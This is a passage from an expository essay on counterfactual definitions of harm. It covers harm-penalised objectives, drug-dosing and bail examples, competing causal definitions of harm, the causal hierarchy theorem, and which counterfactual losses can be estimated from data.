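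The assistant isn't always cautious, though. Multiplying Alice's stake by 20 has an expected return of $2,000 and an expected harm of $158, so the assistant does this unless λ is above about 11.9. At λ = 10, it would still do so despite a 16% chance that she loses money.

The counterfactuals come from assuming that the market would have moved the same way whatever the assistant did. This is reasonable for a small investor, whose trades hardly affect prices. It is much harder to justify a similar assumption about how a patient would have responded to a different dose of a drug.

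### Choosing a dose of aripiprazole

For a more realistic case, Richens and colleagues choose a daily dose of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic. They take their model from Crippa and Orsini (2016), in *Dose-response meta-analysis of differences in means*, who pooled five randomised trials with about 1,600 patients. The outcome is the fall in a patient's score on a scale that rates 30 symptoms from 1 to 7. The model is:

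y = θ₁a + θ₂f(a) + ε

Here a is the dose in milligrams per day, f(a) is a smooth curve that allows the effect to level off, and ε is noise. The pooled estimates are 0.937 for θ₁ and −1.156 for θ₂. With these values, a dose of 19.3 mg gives the largest estimated average improvement over placebo, 10.4 points.

Richens and colleagues set utility equal to y and measure harm against a dose of zero. They treat θ₁ and θ₂ as varying at random around their estimates, with variances 0.03 and 0.10. The difference between a given dose and no drug is then normally distributed with some mean m and standard deviation s, and the expected harm is:

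E[h | a] = s · φ(m/s) − m · Φ(−m/s)

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. At 19.3 mg, m is 10.4 and s is about 3.95, so about 0.4% of patients do worse than they would have without the drug.

With λ = 100, the best dose falls from 19.3 to 17.3 mg, which reduces harm by more than three quarters and the effect by 0.9%. Richens and colleagues report that a lower dose can cut harm by 90% compared with 19.3 mg while losing only 2% of the effect. Their formula puts that dose at about 16.3 mg.

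These percentages are large partly because the harm was small to begin with. The expected harm at 19.3 mg is about 0.005 points, compared with an average improvement of 10.4. Lowering the dose to 16.3 mg gives up about 0.2 points of improvement to avoid less than 0.005 points of harm, which is worthwhile only if harm counts more than 40 times as much as other losses of utility. Side effects could be a better reason for a lower dose, but the model doesn't include them.

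Here too, the counterfactuals have to come from the model. Its main assumption is that a patient's noise term ε would be the same with and without the drug, so it cancels out of the comparison. In one of the five trials, patients' scores had a standard deviation of about 18 points in every group. If that variation were independent between a patient's two potential outcomes, the expected harm at 19.3 mg would be about 6 points, over a thousand times larger than under the model's assumption.

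The variances are also a problem. Crippa and Orsini report 0.03 and 0.10 as variances of their pooled estimates, so they measure uncertainty about the average patient's response, but the harm calculation uses them as measures of how much the response itself varies. Richens and colleagues also assume for simplicity that θ₁ and θ₂ are independent, whereas the meta-analysis reports a covariance of −0.05. Including this covariance reduces the expected harm at 19.3 mg to practically zero. The study is a useful demonstration of the calculation, but it isn't evidence that doctors should prescribe 17.3 mg.

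### Harmful compared with what?

The default action in these examples was to do nothing, but the definition allows any action or policy, such as standard care. Richens and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default. They compare this choice to choosing a control group, without which it makes no sense to ask how effective a treatment is.

The choice can reverse a ranking. These are the expected harms in the two-treatment model under each possible default:

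| Action taken | Default: no treatment | Default: treatment 1 | Default: treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Treatment 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0 |

If treatment 2 is the default, a harm-averse agent prefers it to treatment 1, because 16% of patients would die on treatment 1 but live on treatment 2. Treatment 2 has zero harm, as any action does when compared with itself.

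The top row shows how the definition handles omissions. If clinical guidelines call for treatment 1 and a doctor gives no treatment, the natural default is treatment 1 and the expected harm is 0.3. For a passer-by with no duty to treat anyone, the natural default is no treatment, so the harm is 0. Similarly, Alice does not harm Bob by keeping her golf clubs, but a shop assistant who withheld clubs that Bob had paid for would harm him. The formula gives the intuitive answer in all of these cases, but someone must first decide what the person was owed.

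### Pre-emption and causal paths

If Alice steals Bob's clubs just before Eve would have, the formula gives zero harm because Bob would have lost them anyway. Changing the default doesn't help, because the formula already uses the obvious one, in which Alice doesn't steal the clubs.

Richens and colleagues deal with this by measuring harm along chosen causal paths. Alice's theft affects Bob both directly and indirectly, by stopping Eve. To calculate the direct harm, the analyst holds Eve's actual behaviour fixed (she stole nothing) and changes only what Alice did. Bob then keeps his clubs, so Alice's theft harmed him.

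They then describe two cases with the same causal structure that seem to need different treatment. In the first, Alice steals $1 from Bob and so prevents Eve from stealing $2. In the second, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't stop her, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. Most people would say that Alice harmed Bob in the first case, which matches the direct harm, but not in the second, which matches the total harm. Since the equations are the same, the analyst can't choose between the measures from the causal model alone and has to decide whether preventing the worse outcome should count in Alice's favour.

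### A rival definition

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, build pre-emption into the definition itself. They replace the default action with a default utility d, the level of well-being that the person could reasonably expect. An action harms someone if it meets two conditions, and strictly harms them if it also meets a third:

- **H1:** the person's actual utility is below d.
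- **H2:** the action, rather than some alternative, caused the actual outcome rather than a better one.
- **H3:** the actual outcome is no better than the one the alternative would really have led to.

H2 uses "caused" in the technical sense of actual causation. To test for it, the analyst changes the action and may hold other variables at the values they actually had. One of their examples is a man who dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits him. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him. But the cannonball did not actually kill him, and if the analyst holds that fact fixed, he would have lived without the heart attack. The heart attack therefore caused his death and harmed him.

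In another of their examples, a self-driving car steers into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car, injuring its passenger, Bob. His utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if his car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the other car, and d is 1. If we hold fixed the fact that the cars did not collide, Bob would have been unhurt had his car not steered into the fence, so steering harmed him. It did not strictly harm him, because without steering, his car would actually have hit the other one.

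Bob might reply that the car could have alerted him and that he would have avoided both obstacles. If that is true, the car did strictly harm him. Richens and colleagues' formula can support either side, depending on which default is chosen. The harm is 0 if the default is to carry on driving and 0.5 if it is to alert Bob.

Beckers and colleagues object that a default action is harmless by definition. Suppose a doctor prescribes the drug that the guidelines recommend, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. If following the guidelines is the default, the formula gives zero harm. Richens and colleagues answer that a default is only a baseline and need not be the right action, so the analyst can compare the drug with no treatment. That works, but it leaves a lot to the analyst's judgement. The rival definition has the same weakness, since d also comes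 from outside the model. Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as an advantage, noting that a customer who leaves no tip harms an American waiter, who could expect one, but not a waiter in a European country where tips are unusual.

Their other main objection is that a modeller can tailor the result by choosing the causal paths. Richens and colleagues reply that path-specific effects are standard in causal inference and also require the analyst to specify the paths.

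Richens and colleagues also argue that actual causation finds harm where there is none. In their example, an officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sniper kills the soldier. If the officer had attempted a rescue, a second sniper would have shot the soldier instead. If we hold fixed the fact that the second sniper did not fire, a rescue would have saved the soldier. The officer's decision therefore counts as a cause of the death and as a harm, even though the soldier would have died whatever the officer did.

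In the journal version of *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2024) discuss a simpler case of this kind and accept that intuitions about it are a problem for theories of actual causation. They set the problem aside because it isn't specific to harm.

Richens and colleagues also object to the default utility. Suppose Bob has $1, Alice steals some money from him, and Eve takes pity and replaces it. Bob ends up with what he could expect to have, so H1 fails and the theft does not count as a harm. Raising d would fix this, but d would then have to depend on how much Alice stole.

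Checking for actual causation also differs in practice because it requires searching through alternative actions and sets of variables to hold fixed, which is in general at least as hard as solving NP-complete problems. Beckers and colleagues expect the models used to judge harm to be small enough for this not to matter. Richens and colleagues point out that an exhaustive search is impossible even in their simple dose model, because doses and outcomes are continuous.

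The two approaches also disagree about treatment 1, which is harmless compared with no treatment. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern extend their definition to amounts of harm. Richens and colleagues point out that under the extended definition, treatment 1 causes harm, because 16% of patients in the two-treatment model die on it but would have lived on treatment 2. This definition also requires counterfactuals, since the 16% figure depends on the assumption that resistance to one drug is unrelated to allergy to the other.

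## Why no data set fixes the amount of harm

The harm of 0.1 for treatment 2 rested on an assumption about which patients have the allergy, and no trial can test it. To see why, sort the patients by both of their potential outcomes. Half survive without treatment and 80% survive with it. Let h be the share of patients who would live without the treatment and die with it. The totals then determine the other three cells:

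| | Survives with treatment | Dies with treatment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Survives without it** | 0.5 − h | h | 0.5 |
| **Dies without it** | 0.3 + h | 0.2 − h | 0.5 |
| **Total** | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |

A randomised trial estimates only the totals. Treated patients supply the bottom row and untreated patients supply the right-hand column, but the data do not show which inner cell any patient belongs to. Since no cell can be negative, h can be anything from 0 to 0.2, and every value in that range fits the results of an infinitely large trial exactly.

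The expected harm is h and the expected benefit is 0.3 + h, so their difference is always 0.3, as Theorem 1 requires. But the treatment could be saving 30% of patients and killing nobody, or saving 50% and killing 20%. For a patient who died on the treatment, the chance that they would have lived without it is h/0.2, which could be anything from 0 to 100%.

The same table applies to treatment 1, because its survival rate is also 80%. Doctors who prefer treatment 1 must therefore know something besides survival rates, such as how each drug works in the body.

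### Two models, one set of data

The two SCMs below produce the same data. In both, a coin toss decides who gets the treatment, and W is an unrecorded number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.

- **Model 1:** untreated patients survive if W < 0.5. Treated patients survive if W < 0.8.
- **Model 2:** untreated patients survive if W < 0.5. Treated patients survive if W ≥ 0.2.

Survival is 50% without treatment and 80% with it in both models. In model 1, everyone who would survive without treatment would also survive with it, so h = 0. In model 2, patients with W below 0.2 would live without treatment but die with it, so h = 0.2. Values in between are also possible. For example, if treated patients die when W is between 0.4 and 0.6, h = 0.1.

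A programmer simulating an event with an 80% chance might draw W uniformly between 0 and 1 and arbitrarily write either "W < 0.8" or "W ≥ 0.2". The choice can affect how many patients do worse when someone later reruns the simulation under another treatment with the same random seeds.

Qi and Xiong (2026), in *Same Predictions, Different Harms*, study this problem in patient world models, simulators that generate a patient's health over time under different treatments. In their example, the initial treatment leads to one of three equally likely health states, and half of the patients in each state have a bad outcome. Two simulators can produce every combination of state and outcome equally often under each treatment but differ in how much harm they imply. In the first, each patient reaches the same state under both treatments, so nobody has a bad outcome that the other treatment would have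 prevented. In the second, changing the treatment always changes the state, and a third of patients have a bad outcome that the other treatment would have prevented. Qi and Xiong conclude that checking a simulator's predictions for each treatment is not enough to justify trusting its estimate of harm.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that this kind of ambiguity is normal. The counterfactual level of causal questions, for example, "collapses" to the interventional level in a given SCM if every other SCM that agrees with it on all interventional probabilities also agrees on all counterfactual ones. Controlled experiments could then answer every counterfactual question. The causal hierarchy theorem is that the levels almost never collapse.

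If there are finitely many recorded variables, each with finitely many values, a list of numbers can describe all of an SCM's counterfactual probabilities. Each list is a point in a space, and "almost never" means that the points where the levels collapse have zero volume, just as a line has zero area. An SCM drawn at random from any smooth distribution therefore has zero probability of being one where the levels collapse.

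The two survival rates and h together describe the survival table. The survival rates determine h only if one of them is exactly 0 or 100%. For instance, if everyone survives the treatment, it kills nobody, so h must be 0. Survival rates drawn from a smooth distribution almost surely lie strictly between 0 and 100%.

The proof works by changing the counterfactuals slightly while leaving the results of every experiment the same. Ibeling and Icard give a small example. Suppose a treatment has no effect on anyone, so half of all patients survive either way and half die either way. Now suppose the treatment instead kills a small share ε taken from the first group and saves the same share taken from the second. Survival is still 50% with and without treatment, but h has risen from 0 to ε. The general proof is harder because it must also leave the results of every other experiment unchanged.

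Ibeling and Icard also prove a version for h itself, which they call the "converse probability of necessity and sufficiency". Except in a negligible set of cases, an analyst cannot determine h even with data from every conceivable experiment and knowledge of the order in which the variables occur.

The theorem gives exceptions zero volume in a space of possible models, but they may still occur in practice, because real mechanisms aren't drawn from a smooth distribution over that space. Bareinboim and colleagues give an exception in which the outcome always equals the action, and engineers build many devices that work this way. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) describes another special case, in which the unusual structure of language models makes all three levels take the same form, as long as the question conditions only on the root variable (the one that no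 other variable in the model causes).

The theorem also does not imply that the range of possible values for h is wide. If 99.9% of patients survive a treatment, h is at most 0.001. h is still undetermined in the theorem's sense, but this bound would be precise enough for a hospital's purposes.

Finally, the theorem is about what data can establish without assumptions. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against treating it as a general impossibility result, and *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (Chen and Du, 2025) gives conditions under which every counterfactual is identifiable. One class of models it covers is bijective models, in which different noise values always give different outcomes, so an analyst who knows the equations can recover the noise from the outcome. This requirement is strong. With only two possible outcomes, it can hold only if the two survival rates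 are equal or add up to 100%, which rules out rates of 50% and 80%.

Different assumptions also give different answers for the same patient. *Symmetries of Counterfactuals* (2026) shows that comparing patients with different covariates can sometimes rule out an assumption. In data from ACTG 175, a randomised trial of HIV treatments, this test clearly rejected a model that flips patients' outcomes, much as the ranks are flipped in Alice's case. But it could not distinguish between two standard classes of model.

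### Strictly harmful actions

The table shows that outcome data don't determine harm. Richens and colleagues ask whether a system could still learn to avoid harm by maximising a factual objective, such as one based on feedback from users who dislike harmful choices. They answer with theorems about a minimal standard of safety.

They call an action strictly harmful if some other action has at least as high an expected utility and a lower expected harm. Treatment 2 is strictly harmful when treatment 1 is available, because both have the same survival rate and treatment 1 harms nobody. An agent with any harm aversion, however small λ is, would avoid such an action. An objective is strictly harmful if at least one policy that maximises it sometimes takes a strictly harmful action.

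Theorem 2 is that the harm-penalised utility is never strictly harmful when λ is positive. The proof is that if another action had at least as much expected utility as the agent's choice and less expected harm, it would score higher on utility minus λ times harm, so the agent would not have chosen as it did.

The other two theorems concern changes in the environment. An outcome distributional shift changes only the equation for Y or its noise. Richens and colleagues assume that the user's utility is outcome dependent, meaning that the best outcome under each action is better for the user than the worst outcome under any other action. This rules out, for example, a patient who would rather be treated and die than go untreated and live.

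By Theorem 3, if utility is outcome dependent for the default and one other action, maximising the user's expected utility is strictly harmful after some shift. For example, suppose that after the shift half of patients survive without the drug and half survive with it, and that the two outcomes are independent. The drug then kills 25% of patients and saves another 25%. Giving the drug and doing nothing have the same expected utility, so an agent with this objective may give the drug even though doing nothing causes zero harm.

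### Why retraining doesn't help

Theorem 4 extends the result to every factual objective, provided that utility is outcome dependent for the default and two other actions. The proof constructs environments with identical outcome statistics but different harms. The two treatments can illustrate it:

| Action | Survival in both environments | Harm in environment A | Harm in environment B |
|---|---|---|---|
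| No treatment | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0 | 0.2 |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Environment A is the original model. In environment B, treatment 1 saves everyone who would have died untreated, but it kills a fifth of patients, all of whom would have survived untreated. The better choice is treatment 1 in A and treatment 2 in B.

Suppose a developer in environment A knows that treatment 2 is more harmful and penalises deaths on it. The objective J is 1 for survival, 0 for a death on treatment 1 and −0.1 for a death on treatment 2. Treatment 1 then scores 0.80 and treatment 2 scores 0.78, so the system correctly chooses treatment 1.

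The environment then shifts to B, and the developer retrains the system on new data. The survival rates are the same, so the scores are still 0.80 and 0.78. The system keeps prescribing treatment 1, which now causes twice as much harm as treatment 2. Penalising deaths on treatment 1 instead would lead the system to the less harmful treatment in B but the more harmful one in A. With no penalty, the scores are equal and the system may choose the more harmful treatment in either environment.

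The same applies to any other factual objective J, because it gives each action the same value in both environments. Richens and colleagues also cover cases where one action starts out more harmful than the other. They randomize between the more harmful action and the default, with probabilities that make the mixture's expected harm equal to that of the other action. They then change the counterfactuals to make the mixture either more or less harmful than the other action.

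### How far the theorems reach

The theorems prove that a bad shift exists, but they don't show how likely it is. Richens and colleagues describe factual agents as "guaranteed to pursue harmful policies" after certain distributional shifts, but not after all of them. To get from A to B, treatment 1 must start killing people who would otherwise have lived and also start saving enough others to keep survival at exactly 80%.

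Theorem 3 also depends on exact ties. An agent that maximises expected utility never picks an action if another has higher expected utility, so it can only be strictly harmful when two actions tie. In the example above, if survival on the drug rose from 50% to 50.1%, giving the drug would no longer be strictly harmful. Anyone who cares much about harm would still consider it a bad choice, but that judgement depends on how they weigh harm against benefit. Exact ties have zero probability under a smooth distribution, as do the exceptions that the causal hierarchy theorem excludes.

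Other objectives can fail without a tie. If survival on treatment 2 in environment B rose to 81%, its score under the developer's penalised objective would be 0.791. Maximising that objective would still mean choosing treatment 1, which would have lower survival and more harm.

Richens and colleagues give their own example without a tie, based on the aripiprazole model. They add a noise term that makes outcomes vary widely in untreated patients and less at higher doses. The optimal dose under an objective that penalises variance is then below 19.3 mg, and it falls to about 16.7 mg if the penalty is very large. They state that the lower dose gives less benefit on average and causes more harm.

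Whether this is true depends on how the noise terms are related. If one noise term produces all the variation in response, the expected harm is about 0.10 points at 19.3 mg and 0.14 at 16.7 mg, which supports the claim. If the terms are independent, as the printed equation suggests, the expected harm is about 0.87 points at 19.3 mg and 0.56 at 16.7 mg, so the lower dose is less harmful. The two versions have the same distribution of outcomes at every dose.

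Theorem 4 is also too broad as worded, because it covers "every factual objective." An objective that gives 1 point for taking the default and 0 for anything else is factual, but it is never strictly harmful, because the default causes zero harm and no action can cause less. An agent that always takes the default would be of little use, but the objective is still an exception to the theorem as worded. The proof excludes this case by removing the default from the agent's options.

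A more useful exception arises when the default has the same utility whatever happens. Suppose Alice's default is to cancel her investment, and cancelling pays $80 whatever the market does. Any other choice then harms her by the amount her return falls short of $80, and the records contain that return. An objective that penalises these shortfalls is factual. It is also identical to the harm-penalised utility, so by Theorem 2 it is never strictly harmful. The definition of outcome dependence allows this case, although the proof assumes that the default's utility varies.

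### An objective that needs the answer in advance

The comparison between factual objectives and the harm-penalised utility is uneven. Theorem 2 assumes that the harm-penalising agent calculates harm from the true SCM, using A's equations in environment A and B's equations in environment B. The factual agent gets only the data, which are the same in both environments.

A harm-averse agent that also has only the data must fill in the missing number h with an assumption. It calculates a harm of 0.1 for both treatments if it assumes that each treatment's outcome is independent of the untreated outcome, and 0 for both if it assumes monotonicity. Under either assumption, it is indifferent between the treatments in both A and B, so it may choose the more harmful one. The argument behind Theorem 4 applies to any method that chooses a treatment from the data alone, including one that reasons about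 counterfactuals.

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the SCM is unrealistic in complex settings. They suggest replacing the harm with its upper bound, which in the two-treatment example is the smaller of the survival rate without treatment and the death rate with it. This bound is 0.2 for both treatments. If λ = 1, each treatment scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, compared with 0.5 for no treatment, so the agent treats the patient. Whatever the value of h, the benefit is at least 1 + λ = 2 times the harm. In the worst case, the treatment saves 50% of patients and kills 20%. The agent stays within its chosen limit on harm without knowing any counterfactual probabilities, but it still can't tell the treatments apart.

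The theorems show that, apart from exceptions like those above, no fixed way of scoring actions and outcomes can track counterfactual harm in every environment. This doesn't mean that counterfactual reasoning is enough to make an agent safe, or that an agent without it will cause harm in practice. Information about the mechanism has to come from a source other than outcome records. If pharmacologists discover that treatment 1 has started killing patients who would have recovered, they can update the causal model of a harm-averse agent and leave its objective alone. With a factual objective, the developer would have to notice the problem and write a new penalty.

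Better measurement can sometimes make the choice of objective unimportant. Suppose doctors could test for the allergy in the original two-treatment model. An agent that maximised only survival would give treatment 1 to everyone with the allergy and treatment 2 to everyone else. Survival would rise from 80% to 96%, and neither treatment would kill anyone who would have lived without it.

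## Which counterfactual objectives can be estimated

Outcome data don't determine harm, because harm depends on the combination of outcomes each person would have under different decisions. Some counterfactual objectives don't depend on that combination. For example, a court may want to penalise detaining people who would have committed no crime if released. This penalty depends on what detained people would have done, but the court may still be able to estimate its average from records. Koch and Imai prove which counterfactual objectives can be estimated in this way.

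They use losses, so lower numbers are better. A counterfactual loss ℓ(a; y) assigns a number to each combination of an action a and a list y of potential outcomes, one for every available action. The loss is additive if we can write it as:

ℓ(a; y) = ϖ(y) + Σ ωₖ(a, yₖ), summed over all actions k

The weight function ωₖ(a, yₖ) is the contribution of the outcome under action k when the action taken is a. Each weight depends on only one potential outcome. The intercept function ϖ(y) can combine the potential outcomes in any way, but it doesn't depend on the action taken. Both functions can also depend on the recorded context X, which the formula leaves out for simplicity.

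Koch and Imai proved that, under strong ignorability, the difference in expected loss between any two policies is identifiable if and only if the loss is additive.

### Why the loss has to be a sum

Additivity is sufficient because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Each weight involves one potential outcome, so an analyst can estimate its average from people with the same X who received the corresponding action. The average of the intercept may depend on how potential outcomes are paired within each person, in which case it stays unknown. But this average is the same for every policy, so it cancels when the analyst subtracts one policy's expected loss from another's, and the analyst can find the best policy without knowing it.

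An example with two groups of patients shows why additivity is also necessary. In the first group, half survive with or without treatment and half die either way. In the second, the treatment saves half of the patients and kills the other half. Survival is 50% with and without treatment in both groups, so their data are identical.

Let D(y₀, y₁) be the loss from treating a patient with outcomes Y(0) = y₀ and Y(1) = y₁, minus the loss from not treating them. If the average of D differs between the two groups, no calculation on the data can recover it. Identifiability therefore requires:

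D(1, 1) + D(0, 0) = D(0, 1) + D(1, 0)

When this holds, D(y₀, y₁) equals D(0, 0) + y₀ · [D(1, 0) − D(0, 0)] + y₁ · [D(0, 1) − D(0, 0)], which has no term involving both outcomes. If the intercept is the loss from not treating, the whole loss then has the additive form. Koch and Imai use linear algebra to extend the argument to any finite number of actions and outcomes.

The theorem requires the difference to be identifiable in every possible population, so a loss that isn't additive can still be identifiable in special cases, such as when everyone survives the treatment.

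Sometimes an auditor needs the expected loss itself, for example to check it against a legal limit. The expected loss is identifiable for every policy if and only if we can write the loss without an intercept.

### Harm fails and regret passes

The table applies the condition on D to four objectives. Each entry is the loss from treating a patient minus the loss from not treating them. An objective satisfies the condition if the first two columns have the same sum as the next two.

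| Objective | Survives either way | Dies either way | Saved by treatment | Killed by treatment | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | Yes |
| Regret | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | Yes |
| Harm, compared with no treatment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Deaths plus λ times harm | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 + λ | No |

The harm to a treated patient is Y(0)(1 − Y(1)), which equals Y(0) − Y(0)Y(1). The product Y(0)Y(1) depends on how Y(0) and Y(1) are paired within each patient. It can't go into the intercept because it appears only in the loss from treating. The benefit, Y(1) − Y(0)Y(1), contains the same product, so the product cancels in benefit minus harm.

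The last row is the harm-penalised utility written as a loss. It penalises killing a patient more than failing to save one, in line with the principle "do no harm". With two actions and two outcomes, an additive loss must penalise both equally, so the preference that motivates harm-averse objectives also makes them impossible to estimate from outcomes alone.

Regret is the best available outcome minus the outcome obtained, or max Y(k) − Y(a). The maximum doesn't depend on the action taken, so it belongs in the intercept and regret is additive. The remaining term is −Y(a), so minimising expected regret is the same as maximising the expected outcome.

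The amount of regret is not identifiable. In the example, 50% of patients survive untreated and 80% survive with treatment. If the treatment kills an unknown share h of patients, the expected regret is h from treating and 0.3 + h from not treating, so the difference is 0.3 whatever h is. Regret equals harm when the patient is treated. The two differ when the patient is not treated, because doing nothing causes no harm by definition but involves regret for every patient whom the treatment would have saved.

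### Outcomes with more than two values

Regret passes the test because it is a simple difference between outcomes. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) discusses a formula that Bell proposed in 1982, in which large regrets count disproportionately. An option's utility is its payoff plus 1 − exp(−λr), where r is its payoff minus the other option's payoff.

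Suppose one gamble has a 20% chance of paying $4,000 and another has a 25% chance of paying $3,000. With λ = 0.003, the formula ranks the $4,000 gamble higher if the two are independent. If the $4,000 gamble pays only when the other one does, the formula ranks the $3,000 gamble higher. Each gamble has the same odds in both cases, so data on each gamble separately can't determine which one ranks higher.

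Ratios cause a similar problem. Kawakami and Tian (2026), in *Identification and Bounding of Joint Expectation over Potential Outcomes*, point out that the average of Y(1)/Y(0) is not the ratio of the averages. Suppose that without treatment half of patients live one year and half live four, and that with treatment half live two years and half live eight. If patients keep their rank, treatment doubles everyone's survival time and the average ratio is 2. If the ranks flip, half the patients live eight times as long and the rest live half as long, so the average ratio is 4.25.

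Even counting winners and losers can fail. Li and Pearl (2022), in *Unit Selection with Nonbinary Treatment and Effect*, give an invented vaccine trial with 600 people in each group:

| | Vaccinated | Unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Uninfected | 52 | 329 |
| Infected without symptoms | 512 | 58 |
| Severe illness | 36 | 213 |

The objective is the share of people who would do better with the vaccine minus the share who would do worse. With two possible outcomes, this would equal the difference in average outcomes with and without the vaccine. With three, it isn't identifiable, and even the trial and observational data together only bound it between −0.228 and −0.107. This is because going from severe illness to no infection counts as one improvement, while an additive loss would have to count it as two, one for each step. If two-step changes count double, the objective becomes additive and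 can be estimated from the trial alone, at −0.167.

### Release, supervision or detention

Koch and Imai's main example is a judge who can release an arrestee, release them under supervision such as electronic monitoring, or detain them until trial. Let Y(0), Y(1) and Y(2) be the outcomes under these decisions, where 1 means no crime before trial. Suppose 70% of arrestees would commit no crime if released, 85% would commit none if supervised, and detention prevents all crime.

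A crime adds 1 to the loss. As in Koch and Imai's numerical illustration, supervision costs 0.03 and detention 0.3. Suppose the judge also penalises needless severity in these ways:

- **Supervision:** add 0.2 if the person would have committed no crime on release.
- **Detention:** add 0.5 if they would have committed no crime on release, and another 0.5 if they would have committed none under supervision.

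Each penalty depends on one potential outcome, so the loss is additive:

| Expected loss | Release | Supervision | Detention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Cost of the decision | 0 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Needless severity | 0 | 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.14 | 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.775 |
| Total | 0.30 | 0.32 | 1.075 |

Including needless severity in the loss changes the best decision from supervision to release. The loss has no intercept, so the court can estimate the totals as well as the differences.

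The judge may also want to penalise releasing someone who then commits a crime that supervision would have prevented. Such a person has (1 − Y(0))Y(1) = 1, and this product again makes the loss non-additive. Let q be the share of arrestees who would commit a crime under supervision but not on release. Supervision raises the crime-free share by 15 percentage points, so it must prevent crimes by 15% + q of arrestees. It can't prevent crimes by more than the 30% who would commit them on release. The share of arrestees whose crimes supervision would prevent is therefore between 15% and 30%, and every value in this range fits the data.

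This uncertainty can affect the decision. With a penalty of 0.1 for each preventable crime, the expected loss is between 0.315 and 0.33 for release and 0.32 for supervision, so the court can't tell which is better.

An additive counterfactual loss also requires more data than a factual one. To score a policy of detaining everyone, the court needs to know how the same people would have behaved if released and if supervised. It has to estimate this from similar people who were released or supervised, which requires strong ignorability and enough overlap.

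*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) applies additive utilities to 9,855 bail cases in Utah, in which judges chose between release, low cash bail, high cash bail and detention without bail. A trial randomised whether the judges saw a risk score, but not what they decided, so the analysis must still assume that the decisions were unconfounded. That assumption is more plausible here than in most observational studies, because the judges decided from files without a hearing and the researchers obtained the material in those files.

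Ordinary risk scores predict only what would happen if a person were released. Additive utilities can also include regret for detaining someone needlessly. This could matter in Utah, where judges who did not see the score imposed cash bail against its recommendation to release in 52.7% of cases. Imai and colleagues report that using richer utilities to evaluate and learn decision rules produces substantively different results.

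### Why two options add nothing new

Koch and Imai prove that with only two options, every additive counterfactual loss ranks policies the same way as some factual loss. The bail example shows why if detention is removed. The only counterfactual term left is the 0.2 penalty for supervising someone who would have committed no crime on release, or 0.2 · Y(0).

Subtracting 0.2 · Y(0) from the loss of both options leaves the gap between them unchanged. It removes the penalty from supervision, whose expected loss falls to 0.18. The loss from release is now 0.2 lower whenever the person commits no crime, so its expected value is 0.30 − 0.14 = 0.16. Release is still better by 0.02, but each option's loss now depends only on its own outcome.

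The same step works for any additive loss with two options a and b. The equivalent factual loss is:

ℓ(a; yₐ) = ωₐ(a, yₐ) − ωₐ(b, yₐ)

With two options, a and b, a counterfactual objective either ranks policies the same way as a factual one or can't be estimated in general without further assumptions. In the first case, the factual objective's weight on a's outcome equals the counterfactual objective's weight on that outcome when a is chosen, minus its weight on the same outcome when b is chosen.

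The equivalence holds only within one population because, as Koch and colleagues point out, the discarded term can differ between populations. Suppose two towns supervise all arrestees, and 85% of arrestees in each town commit no crime. If released, 70% would have committed no crime in the first town and 40% in the second. The original loss is 0.32 in the first town and 0.26 in the second, because supervision was needless more often in the first. The factual version gives 0.18 in both. A court choosing a policy for one town can use either loss, but an auditor comparing the towns has to decide whether to count needless supervision.

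### What a third option changes

With three options, we can't always remove the counterfactual terms. Detention carries a penalty of 0.5 · Y(1), and release doesn't. Subtracting 0.5 · Y(1) from every option's penalty removes the term from detention but gives release a term of −0.5 · Y(1), where Y(1) is still counterfactual.

This can affect the ranking. Suppose only 20% of a high-risk group would commit no crime on release, so the expected loss from release is 0.80. The expected loss from detention is 0.75 if 70% would commit no crime under supervision, but 0.85 if 90% would. Supervision is the best option either way, but its success rate determines whether detention is better or worse than release. No factual loss can reproduce this change in ranking, since the outcomes of release and detention are the same in both cases.

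Koch and Imai interpret the result in terms of accuracy and difficulty. Accuracy is how well the chosen action turned out, and factual losses capture only this. Difficulty depends on how many of the alternatives would also have turned out well. Detaining someone who would have committed a crime under any other decision is a good choice in a difficult case, whereas detaining someone who would not have committed one if released is a mistake in an easy case.

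Including difficulty doesn't always change how a loss ranks policies, even with three or more options. Suppose a loss adds the same penalty for every alternative that would have succeeded, whatever the action taken. This total equals the penalties for all options that would succeed, including the chosen one, minus one penalty if the chosen option succeeds. The first part is the same for every action, so the loss ranks policies as a factual loss would. For a binary outcome, an additive loss ranks policies differently from every factual loss only if the penalty for a missed alternative depends on which action was taken. In the bail example, missing a successful release adds a penalty of 0.2 under supervision and 0.5 under detention.

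Additive losses also measure difficulty only in a limited way. Koch and colleagues show that additivity requires the decision-maker to be indifferent to how potential outcomes are correlated. The detention penalty therefore counts a person twice if both release and supervision would have worked. A judge might prefer a single penalty for detaining anyone for whom at least one milder option would have worked. This is a more natural definition of needless detention, but it can't be estimated because the share of such people is 85% + q, which could be anything from 85% to 100%.

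### Checking a loss before collecting data

It can be hard to tell whether a loss is additive, because rearranging it may move a term that seems to break additivity into the intercept. Koch and Imai turn the question into a system of linear equations that depends only on the loss.

1. List every combination of an action and a full set of potential outcomes, and write down its loss. With two actions and two outcomes there are eight.
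2. Treat the values of the weight and intercept functions as unknowns. In this case there are twelve.
3. For each combination, write an equation that sets the loss equal to the sum of the relevant unknowns.
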